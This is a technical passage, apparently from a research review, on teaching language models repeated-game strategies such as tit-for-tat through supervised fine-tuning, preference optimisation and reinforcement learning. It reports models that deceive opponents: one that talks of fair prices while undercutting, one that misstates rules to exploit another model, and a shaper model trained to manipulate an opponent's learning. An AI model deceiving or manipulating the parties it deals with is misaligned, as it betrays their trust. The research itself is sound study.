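The experiment would need little computing time. Arumugam and colleagues' supervised stage for Qwen took about six hours on one graphics processor with 46 GB of memory, for 25,590 training examples across three games. They made three passes through the data, with a learning rate (the size of each weight change) of 0.00002. Sha and colleagues used a rate five times as high, and Hsing and colleagues used one half as high. None of the three groups reports comparing rates, so these are only starting points. A researcher could train a model on tit-for-tat alone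 with settings in this range, saving it several times during training and measuring the response profile of each saved version. Comparing the result with preference training would require another run on the same examples.

### Signs of failure

Some of the problems in this table appeared in the studies above, and others follow from how the loss works. The causes listed are only likely, so they are worth confirming before retraining.

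| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The loss falls but adherence doesn't improve | Reasoning or unmasked prompt text dominates the loss | Plot the loss on the move alone, for each last-round state |
| The model gives the same answer whatever the history | One answer is too common in the data, or the model has no room for the reasoning it practised | Balance the answers, and test in the format used for training |
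| It defects after DC but is right in the other states | The data contains few or no DC examples, so the model learned grim trigger | Add constructed DC histories |
| It follows the rule only in familiar scenarios | Too few scenarios or too many passes | Add scenarios, and compare earlier saved versions |
| It states the right reason but plays another move | The move has too little weight, or the model hasn't learned which letter means what | Give the move more weight, and check the labels in the data |
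| It writes at length and never gives a clear move | The chat format in play differs from the one in training, or the mask hides the token that ends the answer | Compare a training prompt with a test prompt token by token |
| It keeps cooperating with a player that always defects | Too few demonstrations of retaliation, or a filter that removed them | Count the training answers after CD and DD |
| A model trained on generous tit-for-tat never forgives | Each prompt always has the same answer, or the temperature is too low | Redraw the answers on each pass, and read the probabilities directly |

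## Preference optimisation on pairs of moves

Preference optimisation can use the same game histories as supervised fine-tuning, but with a different training loss. This loss is a poor predictor of how the model plays, and it makes generous tit-for-tat very hard to teach.

### Turning a strategy into pairs

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) defines a preference example as a prompt x, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for winning and losing). Here is the end of such a prompt, in a game where W is cooperation and K is defection:

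> Round 1: you chose W and the other player chose W.
> Round 2: you chose W and the other player chose K.
>
> Which option do you choose in round 3? Answer with one letter.

The other player has just defected, so the preferred answer is K and the rejected answer is W. A program can turn an SFT dataset into pairs by adding the other letter to each example as the rejected answer.

If the answers include written reasons, the rejected one can show a specific mistake, such as "The other player usually chooses W, so I choose W." Hsing and colleagues removed answers with retaliatory reasoning from their cooperative training data. SFT could only leave those answers out, but preference training could have used them as rejected answers.

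### The DPO loss

For one pair, the loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the reference model assigns to it. The reference model is frozen and is usually a copy of the model from before preference training. Each fraction shows how much the answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model. The loss falls when the preferred answer's fraction rises relative to the rejected answer's.

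β sets how much a given departure from the reference affects the loss. When β is large, a small change lowers the loss a lot, so the model tends to stay close to the reference. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) and *GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) both use β = 0.1.

With two legal moves the loss depends only on the odds, meaning the probability of the preferred move divided by the probability of the other:

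$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\text{odds}}{\text{odds}_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

Suppose the reference defects with probability 0.2 after the other player defects, which gives odds of 1/4. Before training, the model is identical to the reference, so the logarithm is zero and the loss is −ln ½, or 0.693. If training raises the model's probability of defecting to 0.9, its odds become 9, which is 36 times the reference's. With β at 0.1, the loss is then −ln σ(0.1 × ln 36), or 0.530.

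The model has gone from usually forgiving to usually retaliating, while the loss has fallen by less than a quarter. The SFT loss on the preferred move changes much more:

| Probability of the right move | SFT loss | DPO loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (reference) | 1.609 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.626 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.530 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.438 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.362 |

To reach a DPO loss of 0.1, the model would have to give the wrong move a probability below one in a billion. The loss also depends on β. With β at 0.5, raising the right move's probability from 0.2 to 0.9 would bring the loss down to 0.154.

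Training software often reports a second number, the share of pairs on which the preferred answer has become more likely relative to the rejected one. This doesn't measure adherence either, because a model whose probability of retaliating rises from 0.2 to 0.3 gets full credit for the pair but still cooperates 70% of the time. The decision to stop training therefore has to be based on adherence, and training can end when adherence on held-out histories levels off in every last-round state.

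The two losses also weight examples differently. In SFT, an example soon has little effect on the updates once the model has learned it. In DPO, every pair starts with the same weight, whether the reference model gets it right 2% or 98% of the time. In the example above, the pair still has 82% of its starting weight after the model has learned to retaliate. If most pairs come from mutual cooperation, they therefore continue to dominate the updates long after the model has learned them. This makes balancing the number of pairs across last-round states even more important in DPO than in SFT.

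### Why generous tit-for-tat is hard to teach this way

With the standard payoffs, generous tit-for-tat forgives one third of defections. SFT produces this rate when one third of the training answers to a defection are cooperation. DPO gives a forgiveness rate close to zero when cooperation is marked as preferred in one third of the pairs that follow a defection, even though this is the obvious way to encode the strategy.

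Let q be the fraction of these pairs in which cooperation is preferred, and let z be β times the logarithm of the model's odds of cooperating divided by the reference's odds. The average loss is

$$L = -q \ln \sigma(z) - (1-q)\ln\sigma(-z)$$

Since σ(−z) equals 1 − σ(z), this is the SFT loss for a mixture of answers with σ(z) in place of the model's probability. The minimum is therefore at σ(z) = q, which means z = ln(q/(1−q)). Solving for the model's odds of cooperating gives

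$$\text{odds} = \text{odds}_{\text{ref}} \times \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10. If the reference model cooperates with probability 0.8 after a defection, its odds of cooperating are 4. A label rate of 1/3 makes the fraction in brackets 1/2, so the trained odds are 4 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/256. The trained model therefore cooperates after about 0.4% of defections, which makes it practically indistinguishable from plain tit-for-tat in a ten-round game.

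To get a forgiveness rate of 1/3, the trained odds have to be 1/2:

$$4\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{10} = \frac12 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac18\right)^{1/10} \approx 0.812 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.448$$

This rate is hard to use because small errors in it have large effects. A label rate of 0.44 gives 26% forgiveness, and a rate of 0.46 gives 45%. If a program draws 1,000 labels at random with probability 0.448, sampling error alone can move forgiveness between about 21% and 48%. The program should therefore fix the exact count.

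The right label rate also depends on how the reference model behaves in each state. In Pal and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 26% of the time after CD and 56% after DD. To bring both rates to one third, a designer would have to label cooperation as the preferred move in 50.9% of the CD pairs and 47.7% of the DD pairs. Wording the prompt differently would change these numbers.

The formula gives the final forgiveness rate if training runs long enough and the model can set each probability freely. The rate passes through one third as it falls from 80% to 0.4%, so stopping there could also produce the intended rate, but different prompts would probably reach it at different times. A larger β makes the result less sensitive to the label rate. At β = 1, with a reference model that picks each move half the time, the DPO loss is identical to the SFT loss on the two moves, and the forgiveness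 rate equals the label rate.

Another option is to move the randomness into the prompt. The prompt could report a die roll, with the rule that the player forgives on a 1 or a 2. Each combination of history and roll then has one right move, so ordinary pairs work, although the prompt must also include a die roll whenever the model plays.

### When both moves lose probability

The loss depends only on how the two answers compare, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose the reference model gives W a probability of 0.76, K, the preferred letter, 0.19, and everything else 0.05. After training, the model gives K 0.09, W 0.01 and everything else 0.90. The odds of K over W have again grown from 1/4 to 9, so the loss is again 0.530, but K is less than half as likely as it was under the reference model.

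In play, nine out of ten answers from this model would contain no legal move. A measurement that compares only the probabilities of the two letters would still show 90% adherence. Recording their total probability as well would reveal the problem.

Training is unlikely to make the preferred answer less probable when the answers are single letters. Each step directly raises the score of K and lowers the score of W by the same amount, and other text gains only through side effects in the shared weights. The risk is greater with longer answers, because training lowers the probability of everything in the rejected answer after the first word that differs, and the preferred answer may contain nearly the same words. Adding a small amount of SFT loss on the preferred answer counteracts this, because that loss rises whenever the answer becomes less likely.

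### Pairs that differ in more than the move

If a large model writes the preferred answers and a small one writes the rejected answers, the two sets will tend to differ in length and tone as well as in the move. The model being trained can then lower its loss by learning to write like the large model.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested this kind of problem outside games by comparing two datasets. In one, a fixed pair of models wrote all the answers. The other came from a larger pool of models and a judge. The prompts and the difference in quality were the same, so training should have looked similar if DPO learned only the intended preference. Instead, the training statistics differed substantially, which the paper attributes to other systematic signals in the single-pair data.

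In a repeated game, such a model would write longer or more polished reasons and keep making the wrong move, even though training had made the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one in nearly every pair. It might also associate tone with the move. If every answer that defects in training is curt, a prompt asking for a friendly reply could stop the model from retaliating.

To check whether the model has learned to prefer long answers rather than the right move, a researcher can write a long and a short answer for each move in each test history, four in all, and measure how much the probability of each has risen relative to the reference model. If the long wrong answer has risen more than the short right one, the model has learned length. Raw probabilities can't be compared directly because long answers have lower probabilities than short ones.

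The simplest way to prevent this is to give both answers identical text up to the move. For example, one answer could be "The other player chose K last time, so I choose K" and the other the same sentence ending in W. The shared words have the same probability in both answers and cancel out of the loss, so the training signal comes only from the final letter. This also avoids the SFT problem in which a long reason outweighs the move. The drawback is that the model never learns from such pairs to write the reason.

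### Whether to run SFT first

Starting with SFT makes practical sense because it directly raises the probability of the right letter. DPO changes the probability of one answer relative to another, which may not help if the model rarely writes a legal move. SFT may also be sufficient on its own, since the rejected letter adds no information about the rule.

Preference training is then used to correct the mistakes that remain. A researcher can sample several answers to each history from the SFT model and pair a right answer with a wrong one wherever both occur. This way, the wrong answers are ones the model actually gives, in its own style. If nearly all of its mistakes are failures to retaliate, the training set also needs pairs where cooperation is right, or the model could lower its loss by defecting everywhere.

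For generous tit-for-tat, running DPO after SFT can undo what SFT taught. If SFT has produced a forgiveness rate of one third, and cooperation is then preferred in one third of the DPO pairs, the formula gives odds of 1/2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or a forgiveness rate of about 0.05%. The rate would stay at one third only if cooperation were preferred in half of the pairs.

With LoRA, it is easy to use the wrong reference by accident. *Selective Tie Learning* gets its reference by switching off the added matrices, which avoids keeping a second model in memory. If those matrices already contain the SFT training, switching them off gives the model from before SFT instead of the SFT model. This mistake shows up in the loss on the first batch, which is 0.693 when the reference matches the starting model but would be 0.530 for the example above.

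No study covered here ran preference training on a repeated-game strategy both with and without an SFT stage.

### Shortcuts that more data doesn't remove

A model can learn a shortcut even from pairs that differ only in the move. In the 27-decision set from the section on training data, copying the other player's last move always gives the preferred answer, but repeating one's own last move also gives it in all but one case.

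A simplified model could score each move by two weighted features: whether it copies the opponent's last move and whether it repeats the model's own. At the start of training, every pair changes the weights by the same amount. The weight on copying therefore rises by 27 units, and the weight on repeating rises by 26 − 1 = 25, because repeating gives the right move in 26 pairs and the wrong one in the other. After CC or DD, both features favour the same move, and its score gains 52 units. After CD or DC they conflict, and the right move gains only 2. If the model starts with a 0.2 probability of defecting after both CD and DD, the probability after CD will have risen to only about 0.23 when the probability after DD reaches 0.9. With equal numbers of pairs from all four states, the weight on repeating wouldn't change.

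Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed this problem in general. They divide the features of an answer into causal ones, which determine how good it is, and spurious ones, which only happen to go with good answers in the training data. For a model that scores answers by a weighted sum of features, they approximate the point where training settles:

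$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights relative to the reference, μ is the average difference in features between preferred and rejected answers, and the matrix Σ contains the average products of those differences. By the theorem, the spurious weights generally change if preferred answers have more or less of a spurious feature on average, or if its differences correlate with those of a causal feature. This holds with unlimited data and correct labels.

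A second theorem covers using the model in settings where the correlation no longer holds. The loss in performance has two parts, one due to limited data and one due to the changed correlation. More data of the same kind reduces only the first part.

In the two-feature example, copying separates the preferred move from the rejected one by the same amount in every pair, so the equation has an exact solution with all the weight on copying and none on repeating. In theory, long training would therefore remove the shortcut. But a real model is unlikely to have a single internal feature that represents the other player's last move equally strongly in every prompt, and if that strength varies, the exact solution no longer applies. The equation is also accurate only while score differences are small, and training on pairs with error-free labels eventually pushes them beyond that range.

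### Tie training

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. They pick the preferred answer in each pair by coin flip and leave the DPO loss unchanged.

Labelling tied answers at random trains the model to reduce any preference it has learned between them. If the model favours one answer by a margin m, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) when the label matches that preference and ln(1 + eᵐ) when it doesn't. Each case occurs half the time, so the average loss is lowest at m = 0. The causal features are the same in both answers, so the ties don't directly affect the weights on those features.

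The theory also gives a bound on the benefit. If a fraction α of the training pairs are ordinary and the rest are ties, and the spurious features vary equally in all directions, the spurious weights shrink to at most

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of their former size, where λ₀ and σ² measure how strongly the spurious features differ within ordinary pairs and within ties. If they differ five times as strongly in the ties, making 10% of the pairs ties cuts the weights to 64% or less, and making 25% of them ties cuts the weights to 38% or less.

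Moya and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, which had to choose the better of two hotels for a traveller. Price, distance and rating determined the right answer. Details such as the building's age, lobby size and number of employees were irrelevant but correlated with the right answer in training. The researchers then tested the model with that correlation kept, removed and reversed.

| Training | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
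|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Ordinary DPO produced a model that looked accurate but relied heavily on irrelevant details. Adding ties to the training data removed much of that reliance without lowering accuracy on the original kind of prompt. The extra data alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because adding the same number of ties with little contrast in the irrelevant details raised the score with the correlation reversed only to 77%. Oddly, the model with ties did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, although a model that still relied on the details should do worst when the correlation is reversed. The two test sets may differ in difficulty.

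Ties are harder to find in a repeated game. Under tit-for-tat, one move is always right and the other always wrong, so C and D can never form a tie. Two answers with the same move can, if they contain more than a letter:

> (a) The other player chose K last time, so I choose K.
>
> (b) Thanks for the update! Looking at the last round, I can see that the other player went with K. That settles it for me, and my choice this time is K.

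Ties like this would reduce a learned preference for length or tone. *Selective Tie Learning* makes its test ties in a similar way, by taking 1,000 preferred answers and redrawing the irrelevant content of each four times.

Pairs whose two answers make the same move would not discourage the shortcut "repeat my own last move", because both answers follow it or neither does. One remedy is a game with duplicate moves. Suppose W and M both mean cooperation and have the same payoffs, K means defection, and in the last round the model chose M and the other player chose W. Tit-for-tat prescribes cooperation, so W and M are tied, but only M repeats the model's own last move. Nobody seems to have tried this. Adding CD and DC histories, in which one player cooperated and the other defected, is simpler because the preferred move then contradicts the shortcut.

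Ties in DPO also preserve any bias the untrained model has between the tied answers, such as favouring the letter W or the first option listed. The margin m in the loss measures change relative to this reference model, so at m = 0 the preference between the answers is unchanged.

A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about this work, raised another limit. If the judgement people use to declare ties has a systematic error, tie training won't correct it. The reply was that this is true, but that ties would still reduce reliance on cruder signs of quality. The problem hardly arises for bare moves, because a program can check which move is right, but it does apply to judging whether two written reasons are equally good.

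### Preferences from whole conversations

Conchello Vendrell and colleagues used outcomes instead of a rule to decide which answers were better. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to play three games while talking to a fixed copy of the same model. In rock-paper-scissors, the players talk before choosing. In the Bertrand competition, two firms set prices for up to five rounds, and the firm with the lower price gets all the customers. In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity and a price.

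Each set of preference pairs starts from one conversation, paused at one of the model's turns and copied eight times. The model writes a different response in each copy, and all eight conversations run to the end. Any two responses whose conversations end with different rewards form a pair, with the higher-reward response preferred, which gives up to 28 pairs. Training applies only to the response at the branching point. A response can therefore be preferred because of a sale three rounds later, without anyone judging the response itself.

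DPO was compared with two other methods, GRPO and STaR. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores each response against the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. STaR keeps the conversations with the highest rewards and runs supervised fine-tuning on all the model's turns in them.

| Method | Rock-paper-scissors won | Pricing: share of maximum profit | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
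| Untrained | 31% | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| GRPO | 73% | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| DPO | 71% | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| STaR | 51% | −0.05 | 0.34 |

A score of 0.5 means perfect cooperation for each firm in the pricing game and an even split in bargaining. DPO did best in the two more complex games, while GRPO did slightly better than DPO in rock-paper-scissors. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues write that all the trained models substantially outperform the untrained one, but the model trained with STaR had less bargaining power than the untrained model and earned less money in the pricing game, averaging 9,977 against 15,158.

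The paper suggests that DPO learns more from direct comparisons and that STaR overfits because it trains only on successes. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them. The paper gives no error bars across repeated training runs, and STaR and DPO differed in the turns they trained on as well as in the loss.

In the pricing game, DPO taught the model nearly the opposite of reciprocity. In the sample conversation, two firms sell face cream that costs $70 to make. The opponent charges between $135 and $150 in each of the five rounds, while the trained model talks about fair prices and undercuts it every time, by $12 to $40. Calculated from the prices and the demand formula, the model's earnings are about $215,000. If both firms had charged the most profitable price of $185 throughout, each would have earned about $165,000. Deception earned more than perfect cooperation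 would have because the opponent never retaliated. The reward also included a heavily weighted bonus for steering the opponent into positions the model could exploit.

A designer who wants reciprocity from outcome-based preferences would need an opponent that punishes defection and games long enough for the punishment to matter. Alternatively, the designer can rank answers by whether they follow the rule, as in the pairs at the start of this section.

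An earlier test in the same paper shows the risk of penalising distance from the reference model too weakly. The test used GRPO to train a model on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which it couldn't play paper. GRPO also has a setting called β, which controls the strength of this penalty. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 raised the share of games won from 42% to 58%, but the model then played scissors every time, whatever the opponent wrote.

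### SFT against preference optimisation

A search found no study that applies both SFT and preference optimisation to tit-for-tat or any other named repeated-game strategy, so any comparison of the two methods rests on indirect evidence. The model in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* did learn tit-for-tat behaviour in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but through reinforcement learning.

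The closest evidence comes from GameTalk, where DPO did better than STaR, a form of SFT. But nobody knew the right answers in advance there, and the SFT data came from a weak model's own best conversations. With tit-for-tat, a program can supply a correct move for every history, which removes STaR's main disadvantage. There is therefore little reason to expect DPO to do better than SFT when training on bare moves under plain tit-for-tat.

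A direct experiment would train three copies of one model on the same histories, one with SFT, one with DPO and one with SFT followed by DPO, and choose the checkpoint of each by adherence. Generous tit-for-tat would be the clearest test, because the two losses should produce very different results from the same labels. If cooperation is the right answer in one third of the examples after a defection, SFT should produce a model that forgives about 33% of the time. DPO with β = 0.1 should produce one that forgives about 0.4% of the time if the starting model forgives 80% of the time.

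## Reinforcement learning as an alternative

SFT and DPO require the designer to know the right answer to every training example, while reinforcement learning (RL) requires only a way to score what the model does. This helps little with plain tit-for-tat, because two lines of code can supply the right move for any history. RL is more useful when the designer can judge how a game went but can't say in advance which moves or messages would make it go well.

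### Scoring a move instead of showing it

Suppose a program gives the model 1 point for the tit-for-tat move and 0 for the other one. If the model makes the right move with probability p, its average score is p. The simplest form of RL changes the model's preference between the two moves in proportion to p(1−p), the rate at which the average score rises with that preference. SFT changes the preference in proportion to 1−p, so the RL update is only p times as large.

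| Probability of the right move | SFT push | RL push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

GRPO and DPO differ most where the model needs the most correction. If a model retaliates only 1% of the time and GRPO samples answers in groups of eight, there is a 92% chance that all eight answers in a group cooperate. Every answer then scores 0, which is also the group's average, so the scores provide no training signal. DPO avoids this problem because every pair starts with the same weight, however unlikely the preferred move is.

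So it makes sense to run some SFT before RL, as Arumugam and colleagues did.

RL also has trouble with generous tit-for-tat. Suppose the program draws the right answer to a defection at random, choosing cooperation one third of the time. If the model cooperates with probability p, its average score is

$$\tfrac13\,p + \tfrac23\,(1-p) = \tfrac23 - \tfrac13\,p$$

The score is highest at p = 0, so reinforcement learning leads to plain tit-for-tat, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the same answers would preserve the one-third rate.

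One remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for varying its choices. With a weight of τ on the bonus, the optimal odds of cooperating are $e^{-1/(3\tau)}$, so a forgiveness rate of one third requires τ to be about 0.48. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* used a weight of 0.01 for the prisoner's dilemma. With the scores above, a model trained at that weight would almost never forgive. The die roll suggested for DPO is an easier solution here too.

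RL has two advantages over a fixed set of demonstrations. The model can train on the situations that its own mistakes lead to, which don't appear in demonstrations of correct play. It can also reason in its own words, because the program can score the final move alone. In SFT on written reasons, by contrast, most of the loss comes from the wording.

### What different rewards teach

Designers often reward something other than agreement with a rule, such as the game's own points. The next table shows the best strategy under five rewards. It uses the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and counts only the current round. A 1 means cooperate, a 0 means defect, and "either" means both moves score the same.

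| Reward for a move | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both players' points added together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A penalty for defecting on a player who just cooperated | either | 1 | either | 1 | either |
| Own points plus that penalty, if it is above 2 points | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One point for matching tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

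The second row follows because cooperating raises the joint total from 5 to 6 if the other player cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if the other player defects. In the fourth row, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points, so a penalty of more than 2 points makes it unprofitable. But the penalty doesn't apply in the first round, because there is no earlier move to betray. The model therefore learns suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection.

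Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used two moral rewards in their prisoner's dilemma study. The deontological reward penalises defecting against a player who has just cooperated, and the utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points. They call these rewards intrinsic because each expresses a principle for the agent to follow, separate from the points the agent wins in the game. The opponents included fixed strategies and other learning models.

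They report that the models learned strategies in line with the moral rewards, and that moral training could replace a selfish strategy a model had learned earlier. The second result is informative because a model that has learned to defect rarely tries cooperating, which gives RL little signal to learn from. However, neither result shows that a model learned tit-for-tat, because the utilitarian reward favours unconditional cooperation and the deontological reward alone doesn't determine how to respond to a defection.

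Tennant and colleagues also found that some of the strategies carried over to other matrix games. This kind of reward suits such work because a designer can calculate it for any game with a payoff matrix. The tests are weaker evidence about reciprocity, since an unconditional cooperator also does well in any new game where the principle favours cooperating. The negative result for pairwise games in *Pedagogical Games* is another reason for caution.

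### Why points against tit-for-tat taught defection

When Tennant and colleagues rewarded a model for the points it scored against a tit-for-tat opponent, it learned to defect. This seems to contradict the theory. Cooperation requires a continuation probability of 2/3 with the usual payoffs and at most 0.8 with the others considered earlier, so a model that learned from the consequences of its moves over a long game should have learned to cooperate.

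The likely explanation is how training credits later rewards. Suppose the model and a tit-for-tat player have just cooperated. With the usual payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.9, the plans are worth:

| Plan | Current round only | Whole game |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate always | 3 | 30 |
| Defect always | 5 | 14 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5 | 26.3 |

If the model gets credit only for the current round, the continuation probability is in effect zero. Defecting then scores higher than cooperating in every prisoner's dilemma, whoever the opponent is.

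A later study, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), indirectly supports this explanation. The researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL algorithm, through the TRL software library. They note that the library's default version works only for contextual bandits, tasks where each answer is a separate episode with an immediate reward, so they wrote their own version for games of many rounds. If the earlier study used the default, defection was the highest-scoring behaviour. Repeating the training with credit for later rounds could test this inference.

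Crediting later rounds would not produce tit-for-tat either, because the model would never need to retaliate. Even after mutual defection, giving up one round to restore cooperation is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 points, while continuing to defect is worth 10. So with its own points as the reward and tit-for-tat as the only opponent, a model learns either to always defect or to always cooperate, depending on whether training credits later rounds.

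If an opponent that always defects were added, retaliating would increase the model's score. Grim trigger would still score exactly as many points as tit-for-tat against those two opponents in games without mistakes, so the score couldn't distinguish the two strategies. A designer who wants tit-for-tat in particular should score how closely the model's moves match that rule.

### One recipe, two response profiles

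The moralgym model card shows the fourth reward in the table at work. It compares two small models that had the same training recipe, and gives the probability of cooperating after each outcome, with the model's own move first:

| Model | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Gemma responds to the history much as tit-for-tat would, while Mistral cooperates almost regardless of it. Mistral's few defections all came after mutual cooperation, so they were not retaliation.

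Training used GRPO and LoRA on constructed histories, with one turn per episode. The program drew new payoffs from 1 to 10 for each episode and varied the prompt's layout and wording. The moral part of the reward was −1 for defecting after the other player had cooperated, and 0 otherwise. Either move therefore scored 0 after the other player defected, so both models satisfy this part of the reward almost perfectly.

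The full reward adds the normalised game points to 0.75 times the moral part, and in a single turn defecting always earns more game points. After an opponent's defection, no penalty offsets this gain, so the full reward favours retaliation. After an opponent's cooperation, the penalty for defecting nearly always outweighs the gain, assuming that normalised points run from 0 to 1. Gemma's profile is therefore close to the best available, and Mistral gave up points by cooperating after defections.

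One possible reason is that Mistral almost never retaliated before training either. Its groups of answers would then have contained only cooperation, so GRPO would have had no differences in score to learn from. The training histories would have made this worse, because the other player defected in only a quarter of the constructed moves. The Mistral adapter was also trained for only 70 steps. Measuring both models' profiles before training would show whether this explanation is right.

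Gemma's result is the closest in this literature to a small model with a measured tit-for-tat profile, but the card describes a test of single decisions rather than whole games, and the four probabilities don't cover the first round. Every training episode included a history, so Gemma was never trained on an opening move and will defect there if it applies the reward's logic.

### When the other player is learning too

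In the cases so far, the designer chose the opponent, but RL can also train a model against a copy of itself, so that both players keep changing. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* tested this on open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each game lasted ten rounds, with the usual payoffs. The prompt called the moves A and B and didn't mention a prisoner's dilemma or the number of rounds. Training used a discount factor of 0.9, which plays the same role in the calculations as a 0.9 probability that the game continues after each round.

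All the models initially received higher payoffs than mutual defection gives, but they drifted toward mutual defection as training went on. Mutual cooperation was sustainable at this discount factor, so short-sighted credit assignment can't be the cause.

When reinforcement learning leads to mutual defection, the partner's behaviour is probably the cause. Each player learns as if the other's behaviour were fixed, and it gains by exploiting a partner that forgives more than about 26% of defections, as calculated earlier for a discount factor of 0.9. Few untrained models retaliate often enough to prevent this while also returning cooperation. Once both players defect most of the time, neither gains by cooperating alone.

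Rewarding both players for their joint total fixes the low scores but makes the trained models easy to exploit. This happened in tests on Trust-and-Split, a negotiation game in which two players divide ten coins each round. A private rock-paper-scissors hand determines whether a player values each coin at 1 point or 10. The players exchange one message each and then propose how many coins to keep. Models trained on the joint total earned the maximum with each other, but models trained on their own points exploited them easily.

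### How Advantage Alignment changes the update

To get cooperation that resists exploitation, the researchers adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. It uses a move's advantage, which is how much better a player does after that move than on average, counting later rounds at a discount. Ordinary RL makes a move more likely in proportion to the model's own advantage. Advantage Alignment replaces that number with

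$$A_t^{1} + \beta\gamma\, A_t^{2}\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^{1}$$

Here A¹ is the model's advantage, A² is the other player's, t is the current round, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the weight of the new term. The sum measures how well the model has done so far, with recent rounds counting most. The new term encourages moves that help the other player when the sum is positive and discourages them when it is negative.

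For example, suppose that cooperating now would have an advantage of −0.5 for the model and +2 for the other player. The paper's settings for the prisoner's dilemma are β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If only the last round matters and the model's advantage in it was +2, the sum is 1.8 and the total is

$$-0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 2 \times 1.8 = 1.12$$

so training makes cooperation more likely. If the model's advantage in the last round was −2, the total is −2.12, and training makes cooperation less likely. Ordinary RL would discourage cooperation in both cases, because it would use only the −0.5.

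In half of the games, the model plays an older version of itself, drawn from a pool of saved LoRA adapters. The variety of opponents makes training less likely to get stuck in mutual defection. The method estimates advantages by comparing each game's discounted return with the average return of the other games in its group, so it doesn't need a second network to predict returns.

### How well the trained models resisted exploitation

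In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained models cooperated with each other and with an unconditional cooperator. Against an unconditional defector, they lost points only in the first round. In a sample game, the model defects after the other player defects and cooperates again once the other player does. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift would both keep defecting at that point (after DC), so the paper's description of the strategy as tit-for-tat looks right. However, one game isn't enough to tell how often the model departs from tit-for-tat, and the paper doesn't give a response profile.

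In a game about dividing hats, books and balls, the same method produced something closer to grim trigger, and one defection could lead to lasting defection. Unlike in SFT, the designer doesn't choose which reciprocal strategy the model learns, because the formula rewards reciprocity broadly and takes every earlier round into account.

The strongest test of exploitability was to train new opponents to beat a fixed model in Trust-and-Split. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit OpenAI's GPT-5 nano after about 150 training steps, sometimes by misstating which hand beats which. New models trained against Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate, because nothing else earned more. This fits the earlier explanation that rewarding points against tit-for-tat taught defection because training did not credit later rounds. Here training did credit them, and RL against a fixed reciprocal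 opponent led to cooperation.

GPT-5 nano is a small model that ran at low reasoning effort, and the test against it was a single training run. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best closed models, although the paper draws conclusions about them. Advantage Alignment also found the high-scoring behaviour in only six of eight runs, and the exploitability test used only those six. That test shows that a successful run is hard to exploit, but a designer can't count on a single run succeeding.

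### Training an opponent to be exploited

Garcia Segura and colleagues pursued almost the opposite aim, using Gemma-2-2B. Their method, ShapeLLM, trains one model (the shaper) to influence how its opponent, another model, learns. The two play five 20-round games in a row. The opponent updates its weights after every game, while the shaper updates only after all five. The shaper's prompt also includes a count of each outcome so far, which gives it some information about how the opponent is changing.

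When both models learned in the ordinary way, they ended in mutual defection and earned 1 point per round each. When one model was a shaper, it averaged 3.96 points and its opponent averaged 0.10. The shaper cut its cooperation early in training, held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly cut it further. It did about as well against opponents that initially cooperated 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of the current game didn't produce the same effect.

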